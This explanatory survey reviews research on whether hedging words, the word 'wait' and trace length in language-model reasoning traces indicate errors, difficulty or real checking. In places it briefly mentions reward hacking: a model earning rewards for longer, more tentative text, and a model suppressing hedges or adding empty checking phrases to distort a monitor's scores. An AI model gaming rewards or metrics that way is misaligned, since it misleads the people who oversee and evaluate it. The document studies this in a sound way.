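Wrongly listing "reasonable" as a hedge lowers the score from −6 to −10, even though both sentences containing the word support the reader without reservation. Dropping the negation rule raises the score, because "not clearly" then counts as certainty.

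The published rules also make two mistakes here. They count "you could call" as a hedge, although it is a suggestion and expresses no doubt, and they don't count "not clearly", which does express doubt. The mistakes cancel, so a careful human reader would also get −6. A plausible total therefore doesn't prove that a list works. Checking the list requires comparing individual matches with a person's reading of them.

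### Other ways to build a list

A fixed list can miss phrases that a particular model tends to use. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, therefore made separate dictionaries for seven models. They first asked several language models for words that express uncertainty and words that express checking, and kept those that most of the models named repeatedly. They then took 90 traces from each model, without using information about which answers were right, and collected every phrase of one to three words that appeared in at least nine of the 90.

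To sort these phrases they used an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each phrase received the score

Δ = (similarity to the checking words) − (similarity to the uncertainty words).

Phrases that scored well above zero went into the dictionary of checks, and those that scored well below zero went into the dictionary of hedges. The program discarded everything in between.

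Pandey and colleagues describe this process as free of manual curation, but they chose each model's cut-offs by inspecting the scores and keeping sensible phrases. The embedding model also processes each phrase without its surrounding sentence, so it couldn't have shown that "reasonable" is an assertion in moral explanations. Researchers still need to read a sample. Separate dictionaries also make models harder to compare, because a difference in hedging between two models may come from their dictionaries.

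Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, took a different approach and split qualifying words into four bands with no word in common:

- epistemic modals, such as "might", "may", "could", "perhaps" and "seems"
- first-person doubt, such as "I think", "I believe", "unclear" and "not necessarily"
- contrastive connectives, such as "however", "although" and "on the other hand"
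- frequency and scope, such as "usually", "somewhat", "depends" and "in some cases"

The split is useful because these words have different functions. "However" often introduces a counterargument, and "usually" may simply be accurate. Meaning can vary even within a band. Henselmans and colleagues point out that "may" can give permission and "could" can describe an ability, so their count of modals is an upper limit on real hedging.

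At the other extreme, *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) used one broad list that includes "should", "would", "often", "quite", "relatively" and "basically". It measured the share of sentences with at least one listed expression, so a sentence with four hedges counts the same as a sentence with one.

These choices lead to very different counts. Take the invented sentence "However, the answer should usually be 12, so it may be quite simple." Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's list includes one of its words, "may". The broad list includes four ("should", "usually", "may" and "quite"), but they count as one hedged sentence. The four-band method puts "however", "usually" and "may" in three separate bands. A hedging rate from one study therefore can't serve as a baseline for another, and studies that report one should include the full word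 list and the unit counted.

### How well hedging predicts wrong answers

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues tested their broad list on DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models answered 4,428 competition math problems from Omni-MATH, where each was right about 70% of the time, and 2,088 open-ended, expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where each was right about 9% of the time. The table gives the correlation between the share of hedged sentences and being right, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one.

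| Model | Omni-MATH | Humanity's Last Exam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.14 | −0.04 |

All four correlations are negative but small. The largest accounts for only about 6% of the variation in correctness, and the smallest can't be distinguished from zero. Hedging also rose with difficulty. The median trace had a hedge in about 10% of its sentences on Omni-MATH and about 20% on the harder exam.

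Some individual words were much better predictors. When R1 used the word "guess" on an Omni-MATH problem, its accuracy was 0.42 times its average, or about 30% instead of 72.5%. When Claude used it, its accuracy was 0.80 times its average, or about 55%. The ratios for "stuck" were 0.51 for R1 and 0.78 for Claude, so how strongly a word predicts a wrong answer depends on the model.

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues picked the 25 words most consistently linked to wrong answers and trained a small neural network to predict errors from them. They scored predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Simply calling an answer wrong if its trace contained any of the top five words ("complexity", "guess", "stuck", "hard" and "involved") did nearly as well as their best networks. This rule scored 0.305 on Omni-MATH and 0.215 on the harder exam,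 compared with 0.065 and 0.085 for a cut-off on the model's stated confidence. The rule's advantage may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers seem to have chosen the words using the same answers on which they scored it.

Many of the 25 words are not hedges. They include "positions", "four", "structure", "combination" and "constraints", which would be common in problems about counting arrangements. Both models did worst on discrete mathematics, the branch that covers such problems, with accuracies of 58% and 55%. The word list is therefore probably detecting the topic to some extent. Trace length probably matters too, because a longer trace is more likely to contain any given word. On Omni-MATH, longer traces were also wrong more often, which could make almost every word look like a sign of error. Adding the hedging rate to the 25 words did not significantly improve the predictions.

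Pandey and colleagues combined hedges with phrases that announce a check, such as "let me check" or "substitute back". Their hedge-to-verify ratio is

HVR = (number of hedges) / (number of checking phrases + 1).

A trace with six hedges and two checking phrases scores 6 / (2 + 1) = 2, and with five checking phrases it would score 1. The idea is that checking resolves some of the doubt. The test of this ratio used 5,455 answers by seven models to multiple-choice questions in science, logic and general knowledge. A randomly chosen right answer had a lower ratio than a randomly chosen wrong one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless measure. The model's stated confidence did equally well, and combining the two reached 79%.

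Of the 1,384 traces with no hedges, 96.1% led to a correct answer. Overall accuracy was about 80%, which implies that traces with hedges were still right roughly three times out of four. Hedging was therefore only a weak sign of a wrong answer in this experiment, even though its absence was a strong sign of a right one.

Pandey and colleagues rechecked the 54 apparent errors among the hedge-free traces and concluded that only 8 were real mistakes. The others came from faulty answer keys, formatting or ambiguous questions. This would raise the accuracy from 96.1% to 99.4%, but they did not recheck the answers marked correct or the traces with hedges, so the original figure is fairer for comparing the two groups.

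The usefulness of the test also varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote no hedges in 53.3% of its traces, Qwen3 4B in 4.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.9%. Gemini's share was just 7 traces, 4 of which led to correct answers. For Claude, Gemini and Grok, the researchers had only the providers' summaries of the traces, which may leave out hedges. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that a model or prompt that suppresses hedging, or adds empty checking phrases, could distort their scores.

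Under this formula, a trace with no hedges has a ratio of 0 whether it contains many checks or none. The group with 96.1% accuracy therefore includes both traces in which the model carefully tested its answer and traces in which it just stated one.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, counted a different set of words ("wait", "hmm", "hold on", "alternatively", "maybe", "however", "but" and "okay") in 6,023 answers from a small model trained on R1's traces. Wrong answers contained twice as many of these words as right ones. However, only "maybe" is a hedge, and "wait" alone made up 37% of the matches, so the result is mostly about reconsideration markers and connectives. The counts are also totals per answer, so if the wrong answers were twice as long, the words would have been equally frequent in both groups.

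Ding and colleagues also made the model much less likely to produce the listed words. Accuracy on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems barely changed, and the answers became about 1,000 tokens shorter. This suggests that the words were mostly unnecessary for getting the right answer in this model. It doesn't show that checking was unnecessary, because the model could still have checked its work in other words.

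### Doubt and difficulty

Most of these results could mean either that hedging accompanies poor reasoning or that models hedge more on hard questions, which they also get wrong more often. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, provide the best evidence for telling these explanations apart. They collected 15,282 traces from 15 open-weight models on six sets of questions, some of which included images. They used GPT-4o, rather than word counts, to label which of nine behaviors each trace showed. One was uncertainty acknowledgment, which means expressing doubt, ambiguity or confusion.

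For each behavior they calculated the Behavioral Lift:

Lift = P(correct, given that the behavior is present) − P(correct, given that it is absent).

If a model is right in 60% of traces that express doubt and 75% of traces that don't, the Lift of doubt is −15 percentage points. Nyandwi and colleagues stress that Lift measures association, not causation.

Reasoning models expressed doubt far more often than comparison models without reasoning training. Depending on the question set, doubt appeared in 25% to 85% of the reasoning models' traces and in 4% to 28% of the others', which Nyandwi and colleagues summarize as a three- to sevenfold increase. Yet traces that expressed doubt were less likely to be right, with a Lift of −13.9 points for text-only models and −16.1 points for models that also read images.

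Lift can be negative even if doubt has no connection with the quality of the reasoning. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions with 90% accuracy and 100 hard ones with 50% accuracy, and expresses doubt on 20 of the easy questions and 80 of the hard ones. Within each group, its accuracy is the same whether or not it expresses doubt. The model is then right on 58 of the 100 questions where it expresses doubt (18 easy and 40 hard) and on 82 of the other 100. The Lift is −24 points, entirely because the model expresses doubt more often on hard questions.

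To control for problem difficulty, Nyandwi and colleagues had the small model Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times and compared traces with and without doubt on the same problem. For the reasoning version of the model, the difference in accuracy was +0.6 points, indistinguishable from zero. For the version without reasoning training, it was −9.4 points, clearly below zero. So in the reasoning model, doubt indicated that a problem was hard but did not predict which attempts would fail. The differences were also close to zero for models that read images. These tests cover few models, so the size of the difficulty effect in the largest systems is unknown.

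The doubtful style appears before any reinforcement learning. Nyandwi and colleagues examined two versions of OLMo-3 that had learned only by imitating example answers. The version trained on reasoning traces expressed doubt in 33.1% of its answers, with a Lift of −16.3 points, while the other version expressed doubt in 1.0%. A model can pick up this style from the text it imitates, as with the "hmm" in DeepSeek's training examples.

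The study also reports a very high Lift, +79.6 points in text-only models, for confidence calibration, which means that the certainty a model expresses matches the strength of its reasoning. Separating calibration from doubt is useful, because a model that writes "maybe" at every step expresses doubt but isn't calibrated. However, GPT-4o saw the correct answer when it labeled the traces, and a judge that knows an answer is right will tend to rate the model's confidence as justified. Answers with this label were right 99.6% of the time, so part of the Lift probably comes from the labeling itself. Doubt is easier to recognize from the wording alone, so this problem should affect its Lift much less.

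A single model's answers are more likely to be wrong when they contain more hedging, but a model that hedges more than another can still be more accurate. In the same study, reasoning models expressed more doubt than their counterparts but were more accurate on four of the six question sets. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, found a similar pattern when they trained four small models to look for the best explanation of a set of facts. Training raised accuracy on all 11 new tasks, and expressions of uncertainty also became more common in the model whose traces they analyzed. The researchers had rewarded the use of evidence instead of surface features such as hedging, partly because a model could earn rewards for surface features just by writing longer and more tentative text.

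### Why a warning of error is not evidence of weighing

A hedge can be a useful warning even when no deliberation took place. Suppose a model answers a history question with "The treaty was probably signed in 1848." If the model uses "probably" mainly when its recall is poor, the word gives a reader good reason to look up the date, even though the model named no other year and checked nothing. Conversely, Trace B in the earlier price example contained a real test and a change of answer but no hedges.

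In the experiments on mathematics and science, answers with frequent hedging tended to be less reliable, so the results don't support treating hedging as a sign of careful thought. A low hedging rate doesn't show that the model did little reasoning, since the question may have been easy or the model may write in a confident style. Hedge counts are best used to decide which answers to verify, after they have been tested on the same model and type of question.

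This use is harder to justify for moral questions, which have no answer key. Henselmans and colleagues offer a partial substitute for one. Nine models gave verdicts on 200 ambiguous moral dilemmas, then defended their arguments against critical questions. Two language models scored the defenses for good grounds (whether the claims give enough reason for the conclusion) and sufficiency (whether the whole defense deals adequately with the questions). The table compares low-scoring defenses with the rest.

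| Band | Weak grounds | Other defenses | Weak sufficiency | Other defenses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epistemic modals per 100 words | 1.34 | 0.88 | 1.26 | 0.87 |
| Defenses with first-person doubt | 27.1% | 18.7% | 34.4% | 17.5% |
| Contrastive connectives per 100 words | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Frequency and scope words per 100 words | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Weak defenses contained more modals and first-person doubt. Length doesn't explain the difference, since defenses with low and high scores for grounds had similar median lengths (738 and 767 words). Contrastive connectives were slightly more common in defenses with weak grounds but clearly less common in those with weak sufficiency. A single list that counted "however" as a hedge would have obscured these different patterns.

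The figures for first-person doubt may largely describe one model. Based on the published failure rates, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced about half of the defenses with weak sufficiency. It expressed first-person doubt in 34.8% of its defenses, compared with 17.4% for the other models, which is almost exactly the gap in the table. The result for modals is more reliable because Claude used 1.06 per 100 words and the others 0.90, a much smaller difference than the one between weak and stronger defenses. Even so, the scores come from language models that read the same text and may have marked down some defenses for sounding tentative.

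A qualification can also be the right response to a good objection. Henselmans and colleagues tried to separate justified concessions from evasive ones by searching for phrases such as "you're right" and "on reflection". They found no such phrases in 96.7% of the defenses, and the few matches did not distinguish the two kinds of concession. A model that narrows its claim in response to a good objection may use the same "might" and "perhaps" as a model that is avoiding the question.

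## Testing what "wait" means in a given model

"Wait" is as hard to interpret as "might" and "perhaps". It is the best-known reconsideration marker, a word or phrase used to signal a second look. How often it means that the model has noticed a mistake depends on the model, though readers often assume it does. Most models that write "wait" learned it from their training text, and many also write it after steps that contain no error. Researchers can test a particular model by inserting errors into its traces and counting how often "wait" follows.

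### The "aha moment"

The word "wait" became famous through DeepSeek's R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* includes an example from partway through training in which the model is solving an equation with nested square roots. The model writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again from the first line. The developers also used "aha moment" for the jump in the model's use of "wait", which they took as a real change in its reasoning.

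The timing of the rise suggests that longer outputs may partly explain it. "Wait" became much more common after about step 8,000 of 10,400. At step 8,200 the developers doubled the maximum output length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both output length and accuracy jumped. They also counted reflective words without dividing by output length, as Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inherited, Not Invented*. Longer outputs would have contained more of these words even if the model had used them at a constant rate.

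DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek trained into R1-Zero, already wrote "wait" before that training. When Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave it 500 mathematics questions in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, its answers included "Aha! I can use this" and "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often, but Liu and colleagues found that its reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. Reinforcement learning therefore made an existing behavior more common, and the rise in "wait" can't show that the model had acquired a new ability.

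### Where the word comes from

Kou and colleagues traced the word "wait" through the training histories of 120 models. They counted how often it appeared per 1,000 tokens in answers to MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, and treated it as nearly absent when the rate was below 0.05 (one "wait" in 20,000 tokens).

Their main evidence comes from 18 runs in which developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which has only learned to predict text. The base models almost never used "wait". Training raised accuracy by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word remained almost absent in 17 of the 18 runs. The models didn't switch to "hmm" or "hold on" either. In the three runs the researchers did on Qwen2.5-Math models, "however" began nearly every sentence that opened with a word from their list of revision markers.

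The comparison is clearest among models built on the same base, Qwen2.5-32B.

| Model | Training after the base | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning only | 91.4% | Less than 0.01 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo 32B | Reinforcement learning only | 83.8% | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation of R1's outputs | 89.5% | 3.25 |
| QwQ-32B | Example traces, then reinforcement learning | 89.6% | 4.42 |

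Open-Reasoner-Zero wrote "wait" only 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens, while QwQ wrote it more than 4 times per thousand tokens. The two models were about equally accurate, but using the word to measure rechecking would imply that QwQ rechecked constantly and Open-Reasoner-Zero hardly ever did.

Models usually pick up the word "wait" when developers fine-tune them on reasoning traces. Of 14 such models whose base models did not use the word, 13 wrote it at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens. The other, Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, wrote it only 0.2 times, but began sentences with "but" 98.3 times and "perhaps" 28.1 times per 1,000 tokens. Counting only "wait" would miss this habit.

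The Allen Institute for AI released versions of OLMo-3 from each stage of training, which makes it possible to see when the model started using "wait" more often. The rate was 0.04 after the main stage of pretraining and 4.03 after mid-training, a later stage in which the model learns from more carefully selected text. That text included reasoning traces, which are the likely source of the increase, though the comparison identifies only the stage and not the examples responsible.

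General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, was the exception among the 18 runs. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly in self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." The same recipe applied to the larger Qwen3-14B-Base produced a rate of only 0.04. Kou and colleagues suspect that the smaller base model had learned the pattern from its pretraining data without showing it, but they couldn't check whether that data contained reasoning traces. All 18 runs used models of at most 32 billion parameters and trained them mainly on problems with checkable answers, so the results may not hold at the scale of the leading companies' models.

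### What reinforcement learning does to an existing habit

When a base model already writes "wait", reinforcement learning can make the word more or less frequent, depending on the training recipe. During the Allen Institute's reinforcement learning on the OLMo-3 base, the rate rose from 4.9 per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17.0, then fell to 12.4 by the end. Kou and colleagues trained the same base for 400 steps with their own recipe, and the rate fell to 0.81 times its starting value.

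In another experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct traces in which sentences opened with "Wait," so that the model wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model did not write it once in about 3.1 million tokens, although they had expected it to become even more common. Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6% over the same 400 steps.

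The average answer also shrank from 2,466 to 767 tokens, so the word might have vanished only because training favored short answers. Almost half of the fine-tuned model's answers had hit the 3,072-token limit and earned no reward, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The word again almost disappeared, even from answers that finished within the limit, while accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%. The pressure to be brief therefore does not explain the disappearance. But the small model had only just learned this habit from a few hundred examples, and a habit from pretraining may be harder to remove.

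Training can change how a model uses "wait" as well as how often. On one problem that the OLMo-3 base and its final trained version both solved, the base wrote "wait" 10 times in a 2,162-token trace, and the trained version wrote it 36 times in 2,764 tokens. The base used it to question a result ("Wait, is that correct?"). The trained version also used it to restate values that were already right ("Wait, 2 is 2/1."). The researchers chose this problem by a rule they had fixed beforehand, but it is a single example.

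The rate also depends on the temperature and the prompt. When Kou and colleagues lowered the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 1.0 to 0.6, the trained OLMo-3's rate rose from about 12 to 76.5 per 1,000 tokens, and 29.1% of its answers hit the length limit. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic subjects, the standard prompt with worked examples reduced the rate to 0.22. Comparisons of "wait" therefore need the same questions, prompt and settings. Even then, a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy. The newer Qwen3.8-27B solved 96.4% of MATH-500 with 0.91 uses per 1,000 tokens, while OLMo-3.1 32B Think solved 93.0% with 4.23.

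### The injected-error test

Kou and colleagues tested what "wait" signals in a particular model by comparing how often it appears after an error and after a correct step. The researcher only needs to be able to make the model continue from supplied text, and doesn't need an LLM judge or access to the model's activations. The test has five steps.

1. For each problem, collect the opening steps of a solution and make sure they are correct.
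2. Make a copy of those steps with one arithmetic error.
3. Have the model continue from both versions.
4. Record whether "wait" appears within the next two sentences.
5. Calculate how often it appeared after each version, across all problems.

In an invented example, the correct version ends with "12 rows of 15 eggs make 180 eggs" and the altered version with "12 rows of 15 eggs make 170 eggs". The texts are otherwise identical, so if "wait" follows the altered version more often across many such pairs, the model is responding to the error.

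The hit rate (HR) is the share of altered versions after which the word appears, and the false-alarm rate (FA) is the share of correct versions after which it appears. Two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, combine these rates:

d' = z(HR) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(HR) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For instance, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Most spreadsheets and statistics packages can calculate it.

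The first measure, sensitivity (d'), is how well the word separates errors from correct steps. It is 0 if the word is equally common after both. The second, the criterion (c), is how readily the model writes the word. It is 0 if the model misses errors as often as it raises false alarms, positive if it uses the word sparingly, and negative if it uses the word freely.

For OLMo-3, before and after the Allen Institute's reinforcement learning on the base, the results for "wait" alone were as follows.

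| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| z(HR) | −0.07 | 0.63 |
| z(FA) | −0.85 | −0.66 |
| Sensitivity, d' | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Criterion, c | 0.46 | 0.01 |

After training, for example, d' = 0.63 − (−0.66) = 1.29, and c = −½ × (0.63 − 0.66), or about 0.01. (The z values in the table are rounded, so the "before" column gives 0.78 by hand instead of 0.77.)

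Kou and colleagues describe the trained model's marker as more sensitive but more liberal. "More liberal" means that the model writes "wait" more readily after any step, right or wrong. If that had been the only change, with d' still at 0.77, the hit rate would have risen to about 65% and the false-alarm rate to about 35%. The actual rates were 74% and 25%, so the model also got better at telling errors from correct steps.

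A researcher who wants to use "wait" to find errors also needs to know how common errors are. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 steps contain an error like the injected ones. Before training, "wait" would follow about 47 of the wrong steps and 179 of the right ones, so 21% of its uses would follow an error. After training, it would follow about 74 wrong steps and 229 right ones, which raises the share to 24% but still leaves about three out of four uses after a correct step. The absence of "wait" would be better evidence of a correct step than before, since the share of steps without it that contained an error would fall from about 7% to 4%.

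Kou and colleagues had predicted that "wait" would gradually lose its connection to errors during training, because a successful output earns equal credit for every token, including each "wait" that came after a correct step. They specified in advance that a clear rise in sensitivity would refute the prediction. Sensitivity did clearly rise, both for "wait" alone and for their full list of markers, which includes "hmm", "actually" and "let me check".

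For the full list, they also have results from models that went through fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

| Model | d' before | d' after | c before | c after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-3 7B, reinforcement learning on the base | 0.57 | 1.09 | 0.11 | −0.24 |
| OLMo-3 7B Think, fine-tuned first | 0.82 | 1.02 | −0.14 | −0.19 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B Think, fine-tuned first | 0.97 | 0.86 | −0.20 | −0.05 |

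In the 32B model, reinforcement learning made the markers slightly less frequent after both kinds of step, the opposite of the change in the first row. The models differ in this way even though they come from the same developer and have similar histories, so a result from one model is a poor guide to another, or even to a later version of the same one.

Some systems nevertheless assume that such words have a fixed meaning. *TrigReason* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small model does most of the reasoning and a larger model takes over in certain situations, including when "wait", "hmm" or a similar word appears in several consecutive steps. The system treats this repetition as a sign that the small model is stuck. Overall, the system matched the large model's accuracy, so the rule may suit the small models in that experiment. With a model like Open-Reasoner-Zero,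 the rule would almost never bring in the larger model, however badly the reasoning was going.

The injected-error test has limits too. Researchers have tried it only with arithmetic mistakes that they inserted, and a model may be worse at noticing its own mistakes, since whatever caused a mistake could also hide it. A false alarm is not necessarily a wasted check, because rechecking a correct step can be sensible. The test also records only whether the model writes "wait", and a model can write it, repeat the wrong figure and carry on. Researchers know the correct value, so they could easily also record whether the model restores it (180 eggs in the example) and whether the final answer changes. That would be closer to measuring whether a check could have changed the outcome.

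### What happens when a model can't write the word

Another way to study "wait" is to prevent the model from writing it. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, banned 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and "verify". Whenever the model was about to choose one of them, the program lowered that word's score so far that the model picked something else. The table shows the effect on problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition.

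| Model | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, words banned | Tokens, normal | Tokens, words banned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B | 66.7% | 68.0% | 15,240 | 10,548 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 59.3% | 62.7% | 16,257 | 12,490 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.7% | 64.4% | 14,987 | 12,930 |

The competition has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so these changes in accuracy are too small to interpret. The reductions in length are much clearer. Under the same ban, smaller Qwen3 models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, lost more than 5 points on the 2024 competition and more than 12 on the harder 2025 one.

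Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to training. The smaller models had learned by distillation, which means imitating a larger model's outputs, so they may depend on the phrasing they copied. But their size could itself explain why they coped less well. The two groups' training also overlapped, because QwQ and Phi-4-reasoning-plus learned from example traces before their reinforcement learning.

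Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, used a longer list of words, which they either banned or simply told the model to avoid. They tested two small models distilled from R1. The table gives the accuracy of the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters.

| Test | Normal | Instruction | Ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
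| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 63.7% | 61.6% | 66.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 38.7% | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 21.6% | 23.3% | 23.4% |
| GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) | 91.2% | 87.7% | 89.5% |

The ban did not hurt this distilled model on AIME, which seems to contradict the result for the small Qwen3 models. The length limit may explain this. Yu and colleagues cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, while the models that Wang and colleagues tested averaged more than 12,000 on the 2024 competition. Under a tight limit, a ban that shortens the reasoning can raise accuracy just by letting more answers finish, which could hide any harm from losing the words. The smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME did fall under the ban, from 15.1% to 10.1%.

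Some of the benefit was also unrelated to reconsideration. When Yu and colleagues instead banned ordinary words of similar frequency, such as "which" and "given", the 7B model's accuracy still rose from 63.7% to 64.9% on BIG-Bench Hard and from 38.7% to 39.4% on MMLU-Pro. Banning the reconsideration markers helped more, but that list was broad enough to include "I", "we", "let" and "test", so the experiment provides little evidence about "wait" in particular.

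Telling the models to avoid "wait" was an even less reliable way to remove the word. On MMLU-Pro, the instruction sometimes made them write it more often, so anyone who uses this method should check how often "wait" still appears in the output.

Models can keep checking their work when the usual words are banned. One model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread an arithmetic problem about apples and changed its answer from 170 to 350. Wang and colleagues describe a similar case with Qwen3-32B, which normally worked through the same algebra five times. With words including "check" and "verify" banned, it still discarded a false solution and tested the remaining one in both original equations.

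A comparison on GSM8K suggests that the checks matter more to accuracy than the words. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to label whether each answer contained any reflection. Under the ban, almost all of the 7B model's reflective answers still contained reflection, and accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Under the instruction, many of them no longer did, and accuracy fell by 3.5 points. However, the instruction also required a formal style, which may have lowered accuracy in other ways.

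If accuracy holds up under a ban, the model did not need those particular words to reach its answers, though it may still have needed the checks. A drop in accuracy is just as ambiguous, since a ban can force a model into awkward phrasing that disrupts the rest of its reasoning. A ban also can't show whether "wait" is informative when it does appear, because the word can signal that a model is checking its work even if the model could do the check without it.

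Kou and colleagues did the reverse, inserting "Wait," after correct steps. An LLM judge found that the OLMo-3 base model then revised the step in 11.7% of continuations, compared with 5.0% after a neutral "Next,". For the final trained version, the figures were 20.8% and 5.5%. "Hold on," had about the same effect as "Wait,", so any effect probably isn't specific to one word. The judge agreed only weakly with human labels of the same kind of text, and the researchers treat the result as exploratory.

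## Reading trace length

Counting the tokens in a trace is even simpler than counting its uses of "wait", because it requires no word list. Each token takes one pass through the model, so length is a reasonable measure of how much computation the model performed. People often also treat length as a measure of the problem's difficulty or of the model's useful effort, uncertainty or care. Length does tend to rise with difficulty on familiar kinds of problem, and after reasoning training a long trace is a modest warning that the answer may be wrong. The evidence that length reflects useful effort or care is much weaker, because models often write their longest traces on problems they fail.

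### Problems that take people longer

The main evidence that trace length reflects difficulty comes from a comparison with people. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) compared the number of tokens in a reasoning model's traces with the time people needed for the same problems. The published version covers DeepSeek-R1 and seven kinds of reasoning task. Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that tokens and time had an average correlation of 0.57 within a task, and that the task averages had a correlation of 0.97.

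The 0.97 correlation is based on only seven data points, and it could be high simply because a visual puzzle takes anyone longer than a sum. The 0.57 correlation is better evidence because it concerns problems of the same kind, although it leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained.

Three letters in PNAS, the journal that published the study, disputed what these correlations mean. According to Hu and Wang, Dujmović compared a bird to a car to argue that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism. In a letter that preceded the work with Wang, Hu argued that a trace may be scaffolding, meaning text that shapes what the model writes next without faithfully representing its computation.

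In the third letter, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied the length of traces from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. They also removed the trace altogether. Accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks. The model also wrote about as many tokens for one-digit sums as for two-digit sums, although people took longer over the latter. Vankov and colleagues suggest that training data pair harder problems with longer demonstrations, and that models may simply reproduce this pattern.

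The experiment is good evidence that the extra tokens did little to improve accuracy on those five tasks. But it doesn't show that length fails to track difficulty, since a model could write more on harder problems whether or not the extra text helps. Longer traces also had no room to improve accuracy on arithmetic, because the reasoning models in this dataset solved every problem, as Wang (2026) notes in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*.

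De Varda and colleagues replied to each letter. According to Hu and Wang's summary, they argued that the match concerns which problems are demanding, not whether the algorithms are shared, and that a trace's length can track this difficulty even if the trace is not faithful. This modest claim holds up against most of the criticism, but it does not support the idea that a longer trace shows better thinking.

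Hu and Wang then tested whether the match between trace length and human time depends on the effort setting, using gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Across tasks, the correlation was about 0.89 at all three settings. They acknowledge that this stability would be uninformative if the setting did not change trace length, and on arithmetic it hardly did. It had more effect on tasks with longer traces, but the changes were still small compared with the differences between tasks. The stable correlation is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a model reasoned much more or much less.

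Their arithmetic results are more useful. They compared sums that differed in one respect, such as whether they involved carrying, and the harder kind took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. Each comparison appears three times, at settings that produced almost the same lengths, so the 48 amount to about 16 separate checks. Even so, the result is hard to attribute to chance. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words, and gpt-oss-120b's trace lengths followed the same pattern.

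A sum with a carry has more steps, so a model that writes out its steps could produce much of this pattern without registering that the sum is hard. Work on other problems also suggests that length depends on the number of steps. In *Critical Thinking*, Lee et al. (2025) used problems based on finite automata, simple machines that move from state to state as they read an input. The trace length at which models were most accurate grew with the number of moves the machine had to make, but not with the number of states it had.

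There are also clear exceptions. The Decoder reports a case from Zhang and colleagues in which DeepSeek-R1 used far more tokens to square a number than to add numbers and square their sum, and it was less accurate on the simpler task.

One result that Hu and Wang cite counts against a simple version of the training-data explanation. Models that learned by imitating the traces of reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning had an average correlation with human time of only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. If copying the lengths of example traces were enough to produce the match, imitation should have preserved more of it. But the imitating models may just have copied the lengths poorly.

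### Mazes unlike the training data

Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tested the role of training data on a task where difficulty can be measured exactly. They solved mazes on a 30-by-30 grid with A*, a standard search program that finds a shortest path by repeatedly exploring the most promising square. They recorded each of the program's operations as text, so mazes that required more operations had longer correct traces.

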